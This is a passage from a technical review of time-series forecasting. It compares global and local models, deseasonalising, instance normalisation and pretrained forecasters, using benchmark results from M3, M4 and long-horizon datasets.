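Barker, another commentator on M4, preferred to distinguish structured from unstructured models. In a structured model the designer prescribes the trend or the season, and an unstructured one has to find such patterns in the data. Putting the two divisions together shows what the 2018 study left out:

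| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Trend or season prescribed | Holt-Winters, ETS, Theta | ES-RNN (partly local), interpretable N-BEATS (loosely) |
| Neither prescribed | 2018 networks on raw data | generic N-BEATS |

The 2018 study trained each of its networks on a single series. Deseasonalising the data gave the networks a statistical prior, which helped, but none of them learned from multiple series.

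### How one function can forecast unlike series

In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) prove that for any local method, which fits each series separately, there is a global method that fits a single function to all the series and makes exactly the same forecasts, even if the series have nothing in common. In principle, then, a single function is not too restrictive for a mixed collection like M3. Forecasters had worried that it would be, and pooled only similar series, such as the sales of related products.

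A global method can produce the same forecasts as a local method. A local method fits a separate function $f_i$ to each series $X_i$. A global method uses one function $g$ for every series, but $g$ takes the whole history as its input, and different series have different histories. So $g$ can work like a lookup table that returns Holt's forecast when given the lemonade shop's 36-month history and the ARIMA forecast when given the airline passenger history. If two series have identical histories, a local method also gives both the same forecast, so $g$ can still match it.

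Ordinary regression has no such guarantee. Suppose we predict ice-cream sales and umbrella sales from temperature alone. At 30 degrees, both problems have the same input but need different answers, so no single function can solve both. In forecasting, the input includes the series' own past, which identifies the series.

This proves only that a suitable $g$ exists. A lookup table would be useless for next month's data, and the proof gives no method for finding a better function. The proof also requires $g$ to receive the full history. The lemonade shop's last three months of sales were 1,197, 1,206 and 1,215. A shop with no seasonality whose sales rise by 9 bottles a month could have had the same three figures. The right forecasts for January are 1,088 for the lemonade shop and 1,224 for the other, but a global model with a three-month window must give both the same forecast. A fourth month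 separates them, because September's sales were 1,320 at the lemonade shop and 1,188 at the other. If the data are noisy, separating them takes more months. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore recommend longer input windows for global models than for local ones.

### Trading complexity against the number of series

Their other result concerns overfitting. Let $E_{in}$ be a method's average error on the data it was fitted to, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $E_{out}$ its expected error on new data. With $K$ independent series, each worth $N$ independent observations, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

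$$E_{out}<E_{in}+\sqrt{\frac{\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} .$$

$C$ is the number of functions the method can choose from. For a global method, this is the size of one set of candidates, $|\mathcal J|$. A local method chooses separately for each series, so its $C$ is the product $|\mathcal H_1|\times|\mathcal H_2|\times\dots\times|\mathcal H_K|$.

If a local method picks one of three formulas for each of M3's 1,428 monthly series, there are $3^{1428}$ possible combinations. With $N=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.105. For a global method that chooses among a million functions, it is 0.011. Each local choice is simple, but there are 1,428 of them, and each is based on only one series. The global method could choose among $3^{1428}$ functions before its guarantee became as weak as the local one's.

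So a forecaster with many series can use a much more complicated model than they could fit to a single series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also express this as a parameter budget. If every parameter uses the same amount of memory, a global autoregression can have as many parameters as all the local ones combined.

This argument has limits. The bound describes the worst case, and a better bound doesn't guarantee better forecasts. It concerns the average over all the series, and the local method has the better guarantee for any single series. It assumes that the series are independent, but economic series that go through the same recessions aren't. It also can't explain the success of a generic N-BEATS network for monthly data. That network has about 25 million weights, or some 17,500 for each monthly series in M3, far more than any set of local formulas would use. Early stopping and averaging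 must account for much of its success.

### Pooling without seasonal information

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested the idea with deliberately crude models. The simplest is a linear autoregression, which forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of the last $M$ values, with the same weights for every series. They did not give it the season length, which the local methods they compared it with, including ETS, ARIMA and Theta, all required.

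On the 617 monthly series of the first M competition, this model overtook all the local methods at about $M=25$. It had 25 weights, while the ARIMA models had about 1,600 parameters between them. Its error fell by almost 30% when the window grew from 12 months to 13. The thirteenth month can matter this much because it lets a linear model take last month's sales and add the change between the same two months a year earlier. For the lemonade shop's coming January, that gives 1,215 + (992 − 1,107) = 1,100, close to the true 1,088. The same rule works for a series with a steady trend and no seasonality, so one set of weights can serve both kinds of series.

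The fitted weights were large at seasonal lags and similar across M1, M3, M4 and the tourism data. The model had learned from the collection of series the seasonal structure that a forecaster normally specifies. It could hardly have learned this much from one series, because an autoregression with 40 weights needs at least 80 observations to fit, and realistically ten to a hundred per weight.

Two further experiments help to explain the success. The first divided M4's monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate linear model to each. Accuracy improved even though the series in a random group are no more alike than before, so the benefit must have come from having ten times as many weights. The second compared errors on past and new data. The local methods fitted the past more closely than the global ones did, but lost more accuracy on new data. The classical formulas, refitted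 to every series, therefore overfitted more than a shared network with thousands of weights, although overfitting had been the charge against networks in 2018.

Some prior information still helped. When they pooled all 100,000 M4 series, from yearly to hourly, and gave the models a window of 12 values, the one-step MASE scores were:

| | One model for everything | One model per frequency | One model, told the frequency and other features |
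|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.928 | 0.856 | – |
| Deep network | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.760 |

ARIMA scored 0.762, ETS 0.764 and Theta 0.775. Training a separate network for each frequency improved the network score by 6%, even though each network then had less data. Twelve values cover a year of monthly data but half a day of hourly data, and the network trained on all frequencies evidently had trouble distinguishing them.

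In M3's monthly series, which were central to the dispute, the shortest series limited the length of the window. With that limit, the linear model did not come close to the accuracy of the local methods. A plain deep network came close but did not clearly beat them. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman kept only the longer series and lengthened the window, the linear model beat the local methods. They suspect that earlier networks failed to learn seasonality because they were too simple or had too short a memory, which is consistent with the five-month windows used in 2018.

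### The M3 comparison with shared networks

In their 2022 rerun, Makridakis and colleagues trained each of four networks from GluonTS, Amazon's forecasting toolkit, on all 1,045 monthly series together. Feed-Forward is an MLP with up to three hidden layers, and DeepAR is a recurrent network. Transformer uses attention to weight parts of the past differently. WaveNet, originally designed to generate audio, combines values at increasingly wide spacings.

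The researchers chose the settings by automatic search, validating on the last 18 months before the test period. They trained 50 copies of each network from different random starting weights and took the median forecast, so each "single" network below is already an ensemble of 50. The deep ensemble is the median of all 200 forecasts. The main benchmark was the median of the ETS and ARIMA forecasts. All figures except running times are sMAPE.

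| Method | Training | 18-month average | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | global | 10.41 | 8.55 | 10.06 | 13.81 | 20,680 |
| ETS and ARIMA | local | 10.97 | 7.91 | 10.73 | 15.07 | 78 |
| ETS | local | 11.17 | 8.24 | 10.92 | 15.63 | 34 |
| DeepAR | global | 11.25 | 8.05 | 10.91 | 15.16 | 9,064 |
| Transformer | global | 11.36 | 8.86 | 11.12 | 15.68 | 1,374 |
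| Feed-Forward | global | 11.51 | 10.35 | 11.91 | 14.08 | 1,370 |
| WaveNet | global | 11.51 | 10.06 | 11.20 | 14.50 | 8,872 |
| ARIMA | local | 11.98 | 8.02 | 11.63 | 16.46 | 44 |
| Bayesian network | local | 12.09 | 7.92 | 13.03 | 16.82 | 47 |
| MLP | local | 12.29 | 7.98 | 13.23 | 17.20 | 83 |

The best local network was 8% behind ETS. Training on shared data closed most of that gap, leaving the global networks between 1% and 3% behind. Averaging the forecasts of the four kinds of network then put them 7% ahead.

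Feed-Forward is the most useful comparison because it and the MLP are the same basic kind of network. Its error was 6% lower, although only the MLP's data were deseasonalised and detrended. Averaging probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers list 100 models behind the MLP's score. But Feed-Forward was also larger, better tuned and forecast all 18 months at once. In GluonTS, its default input window is as long as the horizon, so it would see 18 months, compared with at most five for the MLP. The benefit of the longer window is partly tied to shared data, because one short series would have been too little data to fit the extra weights.

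The results are less favourable under MASE. Feed-Forward scored 0.91 against the MLP's 0.96, but DeepAR only matched the local Bayesian network at 0.93, and WaveNet, at 0.97, was worse than both local networks. The deep ensemble's lead over ETS and ARIMA shrinks from 5% to 2%. The evidence for sharing data is therefore weaker for anyone who trusts MASE more, as the same researchers did in 2018.

### The priors that the GluonTS networks kept

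These networks had some priors. The researchers included the Box-Cox transformation as an option for all of them, but the automatic search never selected it. They also considered three extra inputs: each series' start date, category and index number in the collection. The search kept these for Transformer at every frequency and for DeepAR on the monthly and "other" series. The index number is an unusual input for a global model because it lets the network learn something specific to each series, which makes the model partly local.

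GluonTS also has its own defaults. For monthly data, it normally gives DeepAR and Transformer the month of the year and the values from about one, two and three years before, in addition to recent values. Makridakis and colleagues don't mention changing these inputs. If they kept them, the software's designers had already decided that last January matters for this January, much as Faraway and Chatfield did when they chose inputs for the airline data. This is a weaker prior than a seasonal factor, because the network still has to learn how to use the values. But DeepAR's result can't show that a network would have found the yearly pattern without such help. Feed-Forward and generic N-BEATS are better evidence for that, because they work from a plain window of past values.

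The researchers regressed each ensemble's error on five features of the M3 series. The deep ensemble did better with noise and trend, while the ensemble of ETS and ARIMA did better on strongly seasonal series. The differences between the coefficients were small, and the paper gives no standard errors for them.

### Why the result reverses with the horizon

For the first month, the deep ensemble was 8.1% less accurate than ETS and ARIMA combined. It became more accurate than them in the fourth month, and by the eighteenth it was 8.4% more accurate. The local networks instead began well and then fell behind. Neither a lack of priors nor a lack of shared data obviously explains this pattern.

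Makridakis and colleagues suggest that a method's relative accuracy at short and long horizons depends on what it was trained to do. Software normally fits ETS and ARIMA by minimising the error one step ahead, while the deep networks were trained to forecast the whole horizon. To test this explanation, they fitted Holt's method to the 1,045 series twice, first choosing the smoothing parameters to minimise the one-step error and then to minimise the average error over 18 steps. The second version was worse at short horizons and better at long ones. Both versions had the same priors and data, so the training target alone can produce such a reversal. The result also suggests that classical methods could narrow the gap with deep networks at long horizons if forecasters fitted them differently.

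The explanation fits Feed-Forward well, since it forecasts all 18 months at once and was the least accurate of the four models in the first month. It fits WaveNet less well, because WaveNet uses each forecast to make the next and was almost as inaccurate in the first month. DeepAR also forecasts step by step, and it was the most accurate in the first month.

### All of M3, and the failure of the global linear model

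The researchers then repeated the comparison on all 3,003 series. Their table also includes stronger classical methods from other studies. DOTM is an optimised version of Theta, and EXP combines a variant of Theta with smoothed data and reduced seasonal factors.

| sMAPE | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 15.29 | 8.79 | 13.07 | 4.32 | 12.27 |
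| DeepAR | 15.42 | 9.00 | 13.64 | 4.13 | 12.71 |
| EXP | 16.39 | 8.98 | 13.43 | 5.46 | 12.71 |
| DOTM | 15.94 | 9.28 | 13.74 | 4.58 | 12.90 |
| ETS and ARIMA | 16.49 | 9.50 | 13.83 | 4.37 | 13.04 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 8.96 | 13.89 | 4.41 | 13.05 |
| Naive2 | 17.88 | 9.95 | 16.89 | 6.30 | 15.46 |
| Global linear | 16.72 | 17.52 | 17.57 | 4.78 | 16.99 |

The deep ensemble beat ETS and ARIMA by 5.9% and was slightly ahead of N-BEATS, whose best score was 12.37. When the researchers averaged over two successive test periods, its lead over ETS and ARIMA was similar, at 12.60 to 13.50. The ensemble and N-BEATS used very different sets of shared networks but were nearly equally accurate.

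The global linear model also shared data, but it did worse than Naive2 overall. Its window was as long as the forecast horizon (six years, eight quarters or 18 months). It beat ETS, ARIMA and Theta on yearly data, which has no seasonality, but did badly on quarterly and monthly data. Makridakis and colleagues blame the simplicity of a linear model, which can't represent multiplicative seasonality or adapt to many different patterns at once.

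That is plausible for the monthly series, where Montero-Manso and Hyndman also found that a linear model with a short window fell short. The quarterly score is harder to believe, because eight quarters cover two years, yet the error of 17.52 is nearly double that of Naive2. Montero-Manso and Hyndman got good results on M3's quarterly data with linear models, but they divided each series by a measure of its scale before fitting. Makridakis and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. Without that step, the series with the largest numbers would dominate the fit, which could ruin the forecasts for the others. The failure therefore shows that pooling isn't enough when the model is too rigid or the data are badly prepared, but it is weak evidence against global linear models in general.

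### Computing cost

The deep ensemble took 20,680 minutes, or just over 14 days, to train and forecast the 1,045 series. ETS and ARIMA took 78 minutes. These figures exclude the search for good settings, which took another 7,289 hours of computing. About 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, with roughly a third of the computing. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) similarly reports that two or three models are often enough to come close to the best result.

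How much this matters depends on how often the forecaster retrains. In a weekly retail sales example from Januschowski and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, ETS took about 30 milliseconds per series, including fitting. DeepAR took about an hour to train and then 100 milliseconds per series on an ordinary laptop. A company that trains once a month and forecasts every day can spread that hour over many forecasts. M3 is close to the worst case for a network, since the researchers trained everything from scratch to forecast a small collection once.

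### A stronger statistical ensemble

The choice of benchmark is the weakest part of the rerun. Makridakis and colleagues picked ETS and ARIMA as the two most accurate statistical methods from 2018, which they were for forecasts one month ahead. Over 18 months, however, Theta alone had scored 10.89 on the same 1,045 series, slightly better than the new benchmark's 10.97. The benchmark and Theta are level on the full M3 data. The benchmark only just meets Hyndman's standard that any good forecasting software should aim to get close to Theta on this test or beat it, given how old the competition is.

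Nixtla, which publishes the StatsForecast package of fast classical methods, replied to the rerun with a larger ensemble of such methods on M3. Its objection to the benchmark is fair. The deep ensemble's lead falls from 5.9% to 3.5% against EXP, the best classical method in the table, and DeepAR, the best single network, has no lead over EXP. Combining classical methods should improve their accuracy further. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets and found that ensembling consistently improved accuracy. The median of ETS and ARIMA was 2.2% better than ETS alone, and if an ensemble built around EXP gained as much, it would score about 12.4. This is a rough guess, because EXP and DOTM are both related to Theta and may make similar errors.

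A score like that would practically tie with N-BEATS and trail the deep ensemble by about 1%, using a tiny fraction of the computing time. That is a good reason for someone with a few thousand short business series to use classical methods. It is weak evidence that networks need priors, since the networks would have matched decades of work on trend and seasonality mostly by learning from other series. The deep ensemble could also improve, for instance by adding N-BEATS. M3's test values have been public since 2000, so anyone who builds an ensemble now, classical or deep, already has a good idea of which methods do well on M3.

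## Does removing trend and seasonality still help a global network?

A network trained on many series can learn seasonality from them, but removing the pattern first might still improve its forecasts. To find out, researchers have to keep the network and the data the same and change only the prior. The newest such tests, from 2026, are of instance normalisation, a mild prior that rescales each input window by its own mean and spread. With the same transformer, it cut squared errors by more than 95% on electricity data but raised them by 12% to 18% on road traffic. Deseasonalising has also had mixed results, helping most when the series had different seasonal patterns and the network had a short input window.

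### Why raw series are hard for a network

Networks usually fit well inside the range of their training data and badly outside it. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, trained networks with one hidden layer on several curves, including a straight line, a parabola and a sine wave. Beyond the training range, networks with ReLU activation functions continued every curve as a straight line and those with S-shaped activation functions levelled off, so neither kind continued the sine wave.

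They also proved that adding layers or units doesn't help. For a ReLU network $f$ and an input that moves away from zero in a fixed direction $u$,

$$\lim_{z\to\infty}\lVert f(zu)-zW_uu-b_u\rVert=0,$$

where $W_u$ and $b_u$ depend only on the direction. Far enough out, each ReLU unit stays either on or off, and what remains is a sum of straight lines. Their remedy was a new unit, $x+\sin^2(x)$, which lets a network continue a wave indefinitely. This is a weak prior, since it assumes that something may repeat but not how often.

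The proof applies only indirectly to most forecasting. These networks received the position $x$ itself, which is like forecasting from the date alone, and that also did badly in Qi and Zhang's simulations. Most forecasting networks receive a window of past values. If the lemonade shop's sales repeated every year without growth, each December's window would match the previous December's, and the network would never have to extrapolate beyond its training range. So trend is the main extrapolation problem for networks that receive a window.

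Differences in scale cause a similar problem. Suppose a network with a three-month window trains on the first two years of the shop's deseasonalised sales, which run from 1,000 to 1,230. Here are two of the shop's windows and one from a chain that sells 100 times as much, before and after division by the last value:

| | Window | Next month | Window, divided | Next month, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
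| Shop, end of year 1 | 1,090, 1,100, 1,110 | 1,120 | 0.982, 0.991, 1 | 1.009 |
| Shop, end of year 3 | 1,330, 1,340, 1,350 | 1,360 | 0.985, 0.993, 1 | 1.007 |
| Chain, end of year 3 | 133,000, 134,000, 135,000 | 136,000 | 0.985, 0.993, 1 | 1.007 |

The second and third windows are outside the range of the training data until division makes all three nearly the same. A network that had learned to output 1.009 from the first row would then forecast 1,362 for the shop's next month, two bottles too high. Without division, the chain's squared errors would also count 10,000 times as much as the shop's and dominate training. However, as the rerun of N-BEATS suggested, division removes any information about the size of the business.

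### Recurrent networks with and without deseasonalising

Comparing whole methods can't isolate the effect of a prior. In *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods*, Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) compared several networks that learn from many series with traditional models, which tests the network and the shared data together. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) came closer to isolating a prior's effect by training global recurrent networks on six datasets, with and without first removing a fixed seasonal pattern from each series.

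The scores below are sMAPE. Each network score is the median of nine versions of one design, which combine three types of recurrent unit with three training algorithms. The M4 row instead compares a single pair of runs, because the researchers ran this design only once on the seasonal data to limit computation.

| Data | Series | Deseasonalised | Not deseasonalised | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIF 2016, monthly | 72 | 10.53 | 16.05 | 11.88 |
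| M3, monthly | 1,428 | 14.67 | 16.76 | 14.14 |
| Tourism, monthly | 366 | 21.66 | 25.36 | 19.02 |
| M4, monthly | 48,000 | 14.13 | 17.71 | 13.53 |
| NN5, daily cash withdrawals | 111 | 22.12 | 24.22 | 21.57 |
| Wikipedia, daily page visits | 997 | 47.13 | 45.90 | 53.50 |

Deseasonalising helped on all four monthly datasets. On CIF and M3, it helped every network design the researchers tried. On the Wikipedia data, it made forecasts slightly worse, a statistically significant difference. Those series have very little seasonality, and the procedure removed a seasonal pattern from every series, even those without one, so it may have been fitting noise. On NN5, the researchers found no significant difference across all their designs, although the table shows a gap for this design.

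Hewamalage and colleagues attribute the results to how similar the seasonal patterns are across series. The NN5 series all cover the same dates and have nearly the same weekly pattern. The tourism series are also strongly seasonal, but their patterns, lengths and dates differ. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that a recurrent network can learn seasonality by itself if the series share a pattern, cover the same dates and are long enough. Otherwise, they recommend deseasonalising the series.

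Smyl modelled seasonality separately for each M4 series because a shared network can learn a single seasonal rule if every shop sells most in July, but not if the shops' sales peak in different months and the data have no dates.

However, the experiment also changed how trend was handled. When the researchers deseasonalised the data, they also subtracted the latest value of the trend from each window. Without deseasonalising, they only divided each series by its overall mean, so growing series could still move outside the range of values seen in training. Some of the benefit on the monthly data may therefore come from detrending. Training also failed outright in some cases. On the tourism data, four networks without deseasonalising had an sMAPE of 199.97, where the worst possible value is 200.

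### Supplying the time instead

Removing the season is not the only way to supply it. Bandara, Bergmeir and Hewamalage (2019), in *LSTM-MSNet*, tested an alternative on data with several overlapping seasons. One version of their LSTM received deseasonalised data. Another received the original data plus a sine and a cosine for each season,

$$\sin\frac{2\pi t}{s},\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi t}{s},$$

where $s$ is 24 for the daily season in hourly data and 168 for the weekly one. Together the two numbers work like the hand of a clock. The designer still supplies the length of the season, but the network has to learn its shape. These scores are sMAPE in percent:

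| Data | Deseasonalised, mean | Clock inputs, mean | Deseasonalised, median | Clock inputs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, hourly | 10.7 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 300 Australian households, half-hourly | 15.9 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| The same households, hourly | 34.8 | 25.9 | 34.2 | 24.7 |

Deseasonalising had the better mean score on M4, whose hourly series have varied patterns and start at different times. The clock inputs did better on the household data, whose series cover the same dates. Bandara and colleagues report that using no seasonal preprocessing could also beat deseasonalising on such homogeneous data. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases*, an earlier paper from the same research group, had predicted this for related series with known dates.

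On M4, too, the clock inputs had the lower median error, even though deseasonalising had the lower mean error. Deseasonalising must have avoided very large errors on a minority of series, presumably those whose pattern differs most from the rest.

The large gap on the hourly household data may have another cause. The researchers removed a yearly pattern as well as the daily and weekly ones, but the dataset covers only two years. The yearly pattern was therefore estimated from two examples of each part of the year and must be noisy, and adding it back puts that noise into the forecast.

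### Decomposition blocks and linear models

A parallel dispute concerned long-horizon forecasting, such as predicting the next 720 hours of electricity use. Yu, Jiang and Yang (2026) recount in *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* that researchers adapted transformers to this task from 2021 onward. One of these models, Autoformer, moved decomposition from preprocessing into the network. Its decomposition blocks take a moving average of their input as the trend and handle the remainder separately.

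*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DLinear, a linear model that matched or beat complex transformers on several of the standard benchmarks. DLinear splits the input window once with a moving average, multiplies each part by its own table of weights and adds the results. With a window and horizon of 96 steps each, it has about 18,000 weights.

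DLinear's success could look like evidence for decomposition, but some algebra shows otherwise. A moving average is itself a linear operation, so we can write it as a matrix $A$ that multiplies the window $x$. DLinear's forecast, leaving out constants, is then

$$W_1Ax+W_2(x-Ax)=\big(W_1A+W_2(I-A)\big)x,$$

which is a single linear layer. Any linear layer $W$ can also be written in DLinear's form by setting $W_1=W_2=W$. Decomposition therefore doesn't change which forecasts a linear model can make, although it might change how easily training finds the good ones.

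Yu and colleagues' scores suggest that decomposition makes little difference in training either. They tested a plain linear layer on ETTh1 and ETTh2, which are hourly readings from electricity transformers, and on daily exchange rates. Without instance normalisation or decomposition, its mean squared errors were 0.457, 0.480 and 0.298. When they reran DLinear, apparently also without instance normalisation, its errors were 0.456, 0.488 and 0.294.

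Later transformers did better against DLinear. The table gives mean squared errors on standardised data, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. Crossformer and PatchTST are transformers from 2023. The last column gives the errors of a linear layer that Yu and colleagues trained on all the variables in a dataset and then fine-tuned for each one, with nearly full instance normalisation.

| Data | DLinear | Crossformer | PatchTST | Normalised linear layer |
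|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.456 | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.444 |
| ETTh2 | 0.559 | 0.942 | 0.387 | 0.372 |
| ETTm1 | 0.403 | 0.513 | 0.387 | 0.393 |
| ETTm2 | 0.350 | 0.757 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Weather | 0.265 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.236 |
| Exchange rates | 0.354 | 0.940 | 0.366 | 0.315 |
| Electricity | 0.212 | 0.244 | 0.205 | – |
| Traffic | 0.625 | 0.550 | 0.481 | – |
| Solar | 0.330 | 0.641 | 0.270 | – |

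DLinear beat Crossformer on seven of the nine datasets but lost to PatchTST on seven. The normalised linear layer matched or beat PatchTST on five of the six datasets where Yu and colleagues tried it. Much of PatchTST's lead over DLinear on these datasets therefore does not seem to depend on attention. On ETTh2, nearly full normalisation alone reduced the plain linear layer's error from 0.480 to 0.373, a far larger effect than decomposition had.

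All these models had a window of only 96 steps, which covers four days of hourly data and 16 hours of the ten-minute weather data. The window covered a full week only for the daily exchange rates, so results on the other datasets can't show how well the models would learn weekly patterns from a longer window.

### How instance normalisation works

The version in common use is reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, set out the steps. Compute the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of the input window, normalise the window, run the network $f$ on it, and reverse the operation on the output:

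$$\tilde x=\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x},\qquad \hat y=\sigma_x f(\tilde x)+\mu_x .$$

The original version also has a learned scale and offset, which the network shares across all windows. Here is the calculation for the lemonade shop's actual sales, with a window of one year:

| | Year 2 as window | Year 3 as window |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,176 | 1,296 |
| Standard deviation | 202 | 221 |
| January in the window, normalised | −1.39 | −1.37 |
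| July in the window, normalised | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| Following January, normalised | −0.91 | −0.94 |
| Following July, normalised | 2.55 | 2.48 |

If a network learned to output −0.91 and 2.55 from the first column, then given year 3 it would forecast 1,094 bottles for the next January and 1,860 for the next July, close to the true figures of 1,088 and 1,846. Normalisation brings the growing series back into the training range without removing its seasonality, and it doesn't require anyone to specify the twelve-month period.

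Normalising each window assumes that its level and spread matter only for rescaling the forecast. That can be wrong. A road near capacity has less room for extra traffic than a quiet one, but their windows may look identical after normalisation.

### The 2025 and 2026 ablations

Berthelier and colleagues tested RevIN on PatchTST, keeping the architecture and training settings fixed. The baseline was standard normalisation, which uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set. They scored forecasts for users and dates not in the training data and averaged the results over five runs. The figures are mean squared errors for RevIN without the learned scale and offset, and are comparable only within a row.

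| Data | Window and horizon | Standard | RevIN | RevIN, loss on normalised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168, 24 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Electricity | 504, 504 | 23.04 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Solar | 168, 24 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Solar | 504, 504 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Traffic | 168, 24 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Traffic | 504, 504 | 6.99 | 8.29 | 8.26 |

The learned scale and offset made almost no difference. Computing the training loss before reversing the normalisation helped considerably on electricity, probably because it gives small and large users equal weight. Berthelier and colleagues attribute the poor results on traffic to how little those series differ from one another or change over time. Normalisation therefore had little shift to correct, and it discarded useful information about the level. The huge gain on electricity is partly due to testing on new users,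 whose consumption could be far from anything in training.

Yu and colleagues ran a similar ablation on nine datasets, mostly with simpler networks and with one run each. Compared with no instance normalisation, full RevIN lowered the squared error on four datasets, raised it on four and left it unchanged on Weather. The error fell most on ETTh2, from 0.480 to 0.377, and rose most on exchange rates, from 0.298 to 0.355. RevIN lowered the absolute error on seven of the nine. They also tried removing only part of the mean and spread, on a scale from 0 (no normalisation) to 1 (full RevIN). A setting of 0.99 gave a lower squared error than full RevIN on all nine datasets, though often by very little.

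The two studies disagree on both Solar and Traffic. In Yu and colleagues' tests, RevIN made forecasts worse on Solar and better on Traffic. They had already standardised the data and tested on later dates of the same series, where a solar plant's usual level is familiar and therefore informative. That could explain the Solar result but not the Traffic one, so a forecaster should choose a normalisation by testing it on held-out data rather than by the dataset's name.

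Most evidence on decomposition in recent networks comes from people testing their own designs. *TimeAPN* (2026) reports noticeably worse forecasts after removing all its frequency-based parts, including a step that splits the series by frequency. *TimeEmb* (2025) removed three parts (RevIN, a frequency filter and a learned component that stays constant over time) and found that the constant component contributed most. Such tests tend to favour the part being removed, because the designers built and tuned everything else around it. *FreqLite* (2026) describes three of the standard benchmarks, ETTh1, ETTm2 and Weather, as largely stationary, so they are only a mild test of methods for handling trend.

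### Window length and the number of series

A longer input window can replace deseasonalising, as the daily data from Hewamalage and colleagues show. Their first set of networks had a window of nine days, barely more than one weekly season. They then tried windows slightly longer than the forecast horizon, which meant 70 days for NN5 and about 74 for Wikipedia. These are again median sMAPE scores for nine networks:

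| Data and window | Deseasonalised | Not deseasonalised |
|---|---|---|
| NN5, 9 days | 22.12 | 24.22 |
| NN5, 70 days | 22.96 | 22.78 |
| Wikipedia, 9 days | 47.13 | 45.90 |
| Wikipedia, 74 days | 46.54 | 45.90 |

On NN5, deseasonalising reduced error by about two points with the short window but did not reduce it with the ten-week window. The longer window lets the network compare each Monday with several earlier ones, which is roughly what deseasonalising does.

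Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, provide a cleaner test, but they fitted simple machine-learning methods to one M4 series at a time, not global networks. The window covered at least one full season. They always removed a linear trend, so the two versions of each method differ only in whether the data were deseasonalised. They scored the forecasts by OWA.

| Method | Monthly, seasonal | Monthly, deseasonalised | Hourly, seasonal | Hourly, deseasonalised |
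|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.008 | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.493 |
| Boosted trees | 1.129 | 1.118 | 0.611 | 0.496 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.272 | 1.257 | 0.630 | 0.544 |
| Linear regression | 2.169 | 2.160 | 0.654 | 0.501 |

Deseasonalising improved the monthly scores by about 1%. In the 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues, where the network had at most five months of input, deseasonalising reduced sMAPE by 11%. The methods and data differ, but we would expect this gap if deseasonalising had mainly been compensating for the short input.

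On hourly data it improved the scores by 14% to 23%, even with a window of a full day. M4's hourly series are much more seasonal than its monthly ones. On a scale where Naive2 scores 1, repeating the last value without seasonal adjustment scores 3.593 on the hourly data and 1.095 on the monthly data. Each hourly series also covers at least 29 full days, enough to estimate a daily pattern accurately.

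The effect of the number of series is less clear. Networks that learn from one short series have the most to gain from a prior, as the early studies found, but training on more series did not reliably remove the need for it. Hewamalage and colleagues' network did much worse without deseasonalising on M4's 48,000 monthly series, yet on NN5, 111 series were enough for it to do without deseasonalising once its window was long. Generic N-BEATS did well on the same 48,000 M4 series without deseasonalising, but its windows were at least 36 months long, versus roughly 15 to 22 for the recurrent networks, and it had a different architecture and a much larger ensemble.

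Deseasonalising is still a sensible default when there are few series, when the input window covers little more than one season, or when the series peak at different times and have no dates attached. A global network can usually do without it when the window covers several seasons and many series share a seasonal pattern. Trend needs more care even then, because a growing series can exceed the range of the training data however long the window is.

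## Where pretrained forecasters get their knowledge of trend and seasonality

The networks discussed so far mostly learned from the same collection of series that they later forecast. Researchers train a pretrained forecaster once, on a very large collection, and users then apply it to new series without further training (zero-shot). Nobody deseasonalises the new series or enters the length of its season, but there is a dispute over whether pretraining removed these priors or moved them into the data. The designers of most leading models write formulas for trends and seasons, generate millions of artificial series from them and add these to the training data. In *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026), small models trained on artificial series with almost no daily cycles failed on hourly data, and adding the cycles cut their errors by 43% to 63%.

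### Learning how to fit a series

The idea goes back to *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting* (2020), a follow-up to N-BEATS by Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues. They trained the network on one collection, either M4 or FRED (290,000 economic series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis), then froze its weights and used it to forecast a different collection, one series at a time. They also divided each input window by its largest value so that a difference in scale between the collections would not ruin the forecasts.

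| N-BEATS trained on | M4 sMAPE | M3 sMAPE | Tourism MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same collection | 11.14 | 12.37 | 18.52 |
| M4 | – | 12.44 | 18.82 |
| FRED | 11.70 | 12.69 | 19.94 |

Training on M4 instead of M3 raised the error on M3 by less than 1%, and even the network trained on FRED forecast M3 and tourism more accurately than Theta. DeepAR transferred less well, with its error on M3 rising from 12.67 to 14.76 when it trained on M4 instead of M3.

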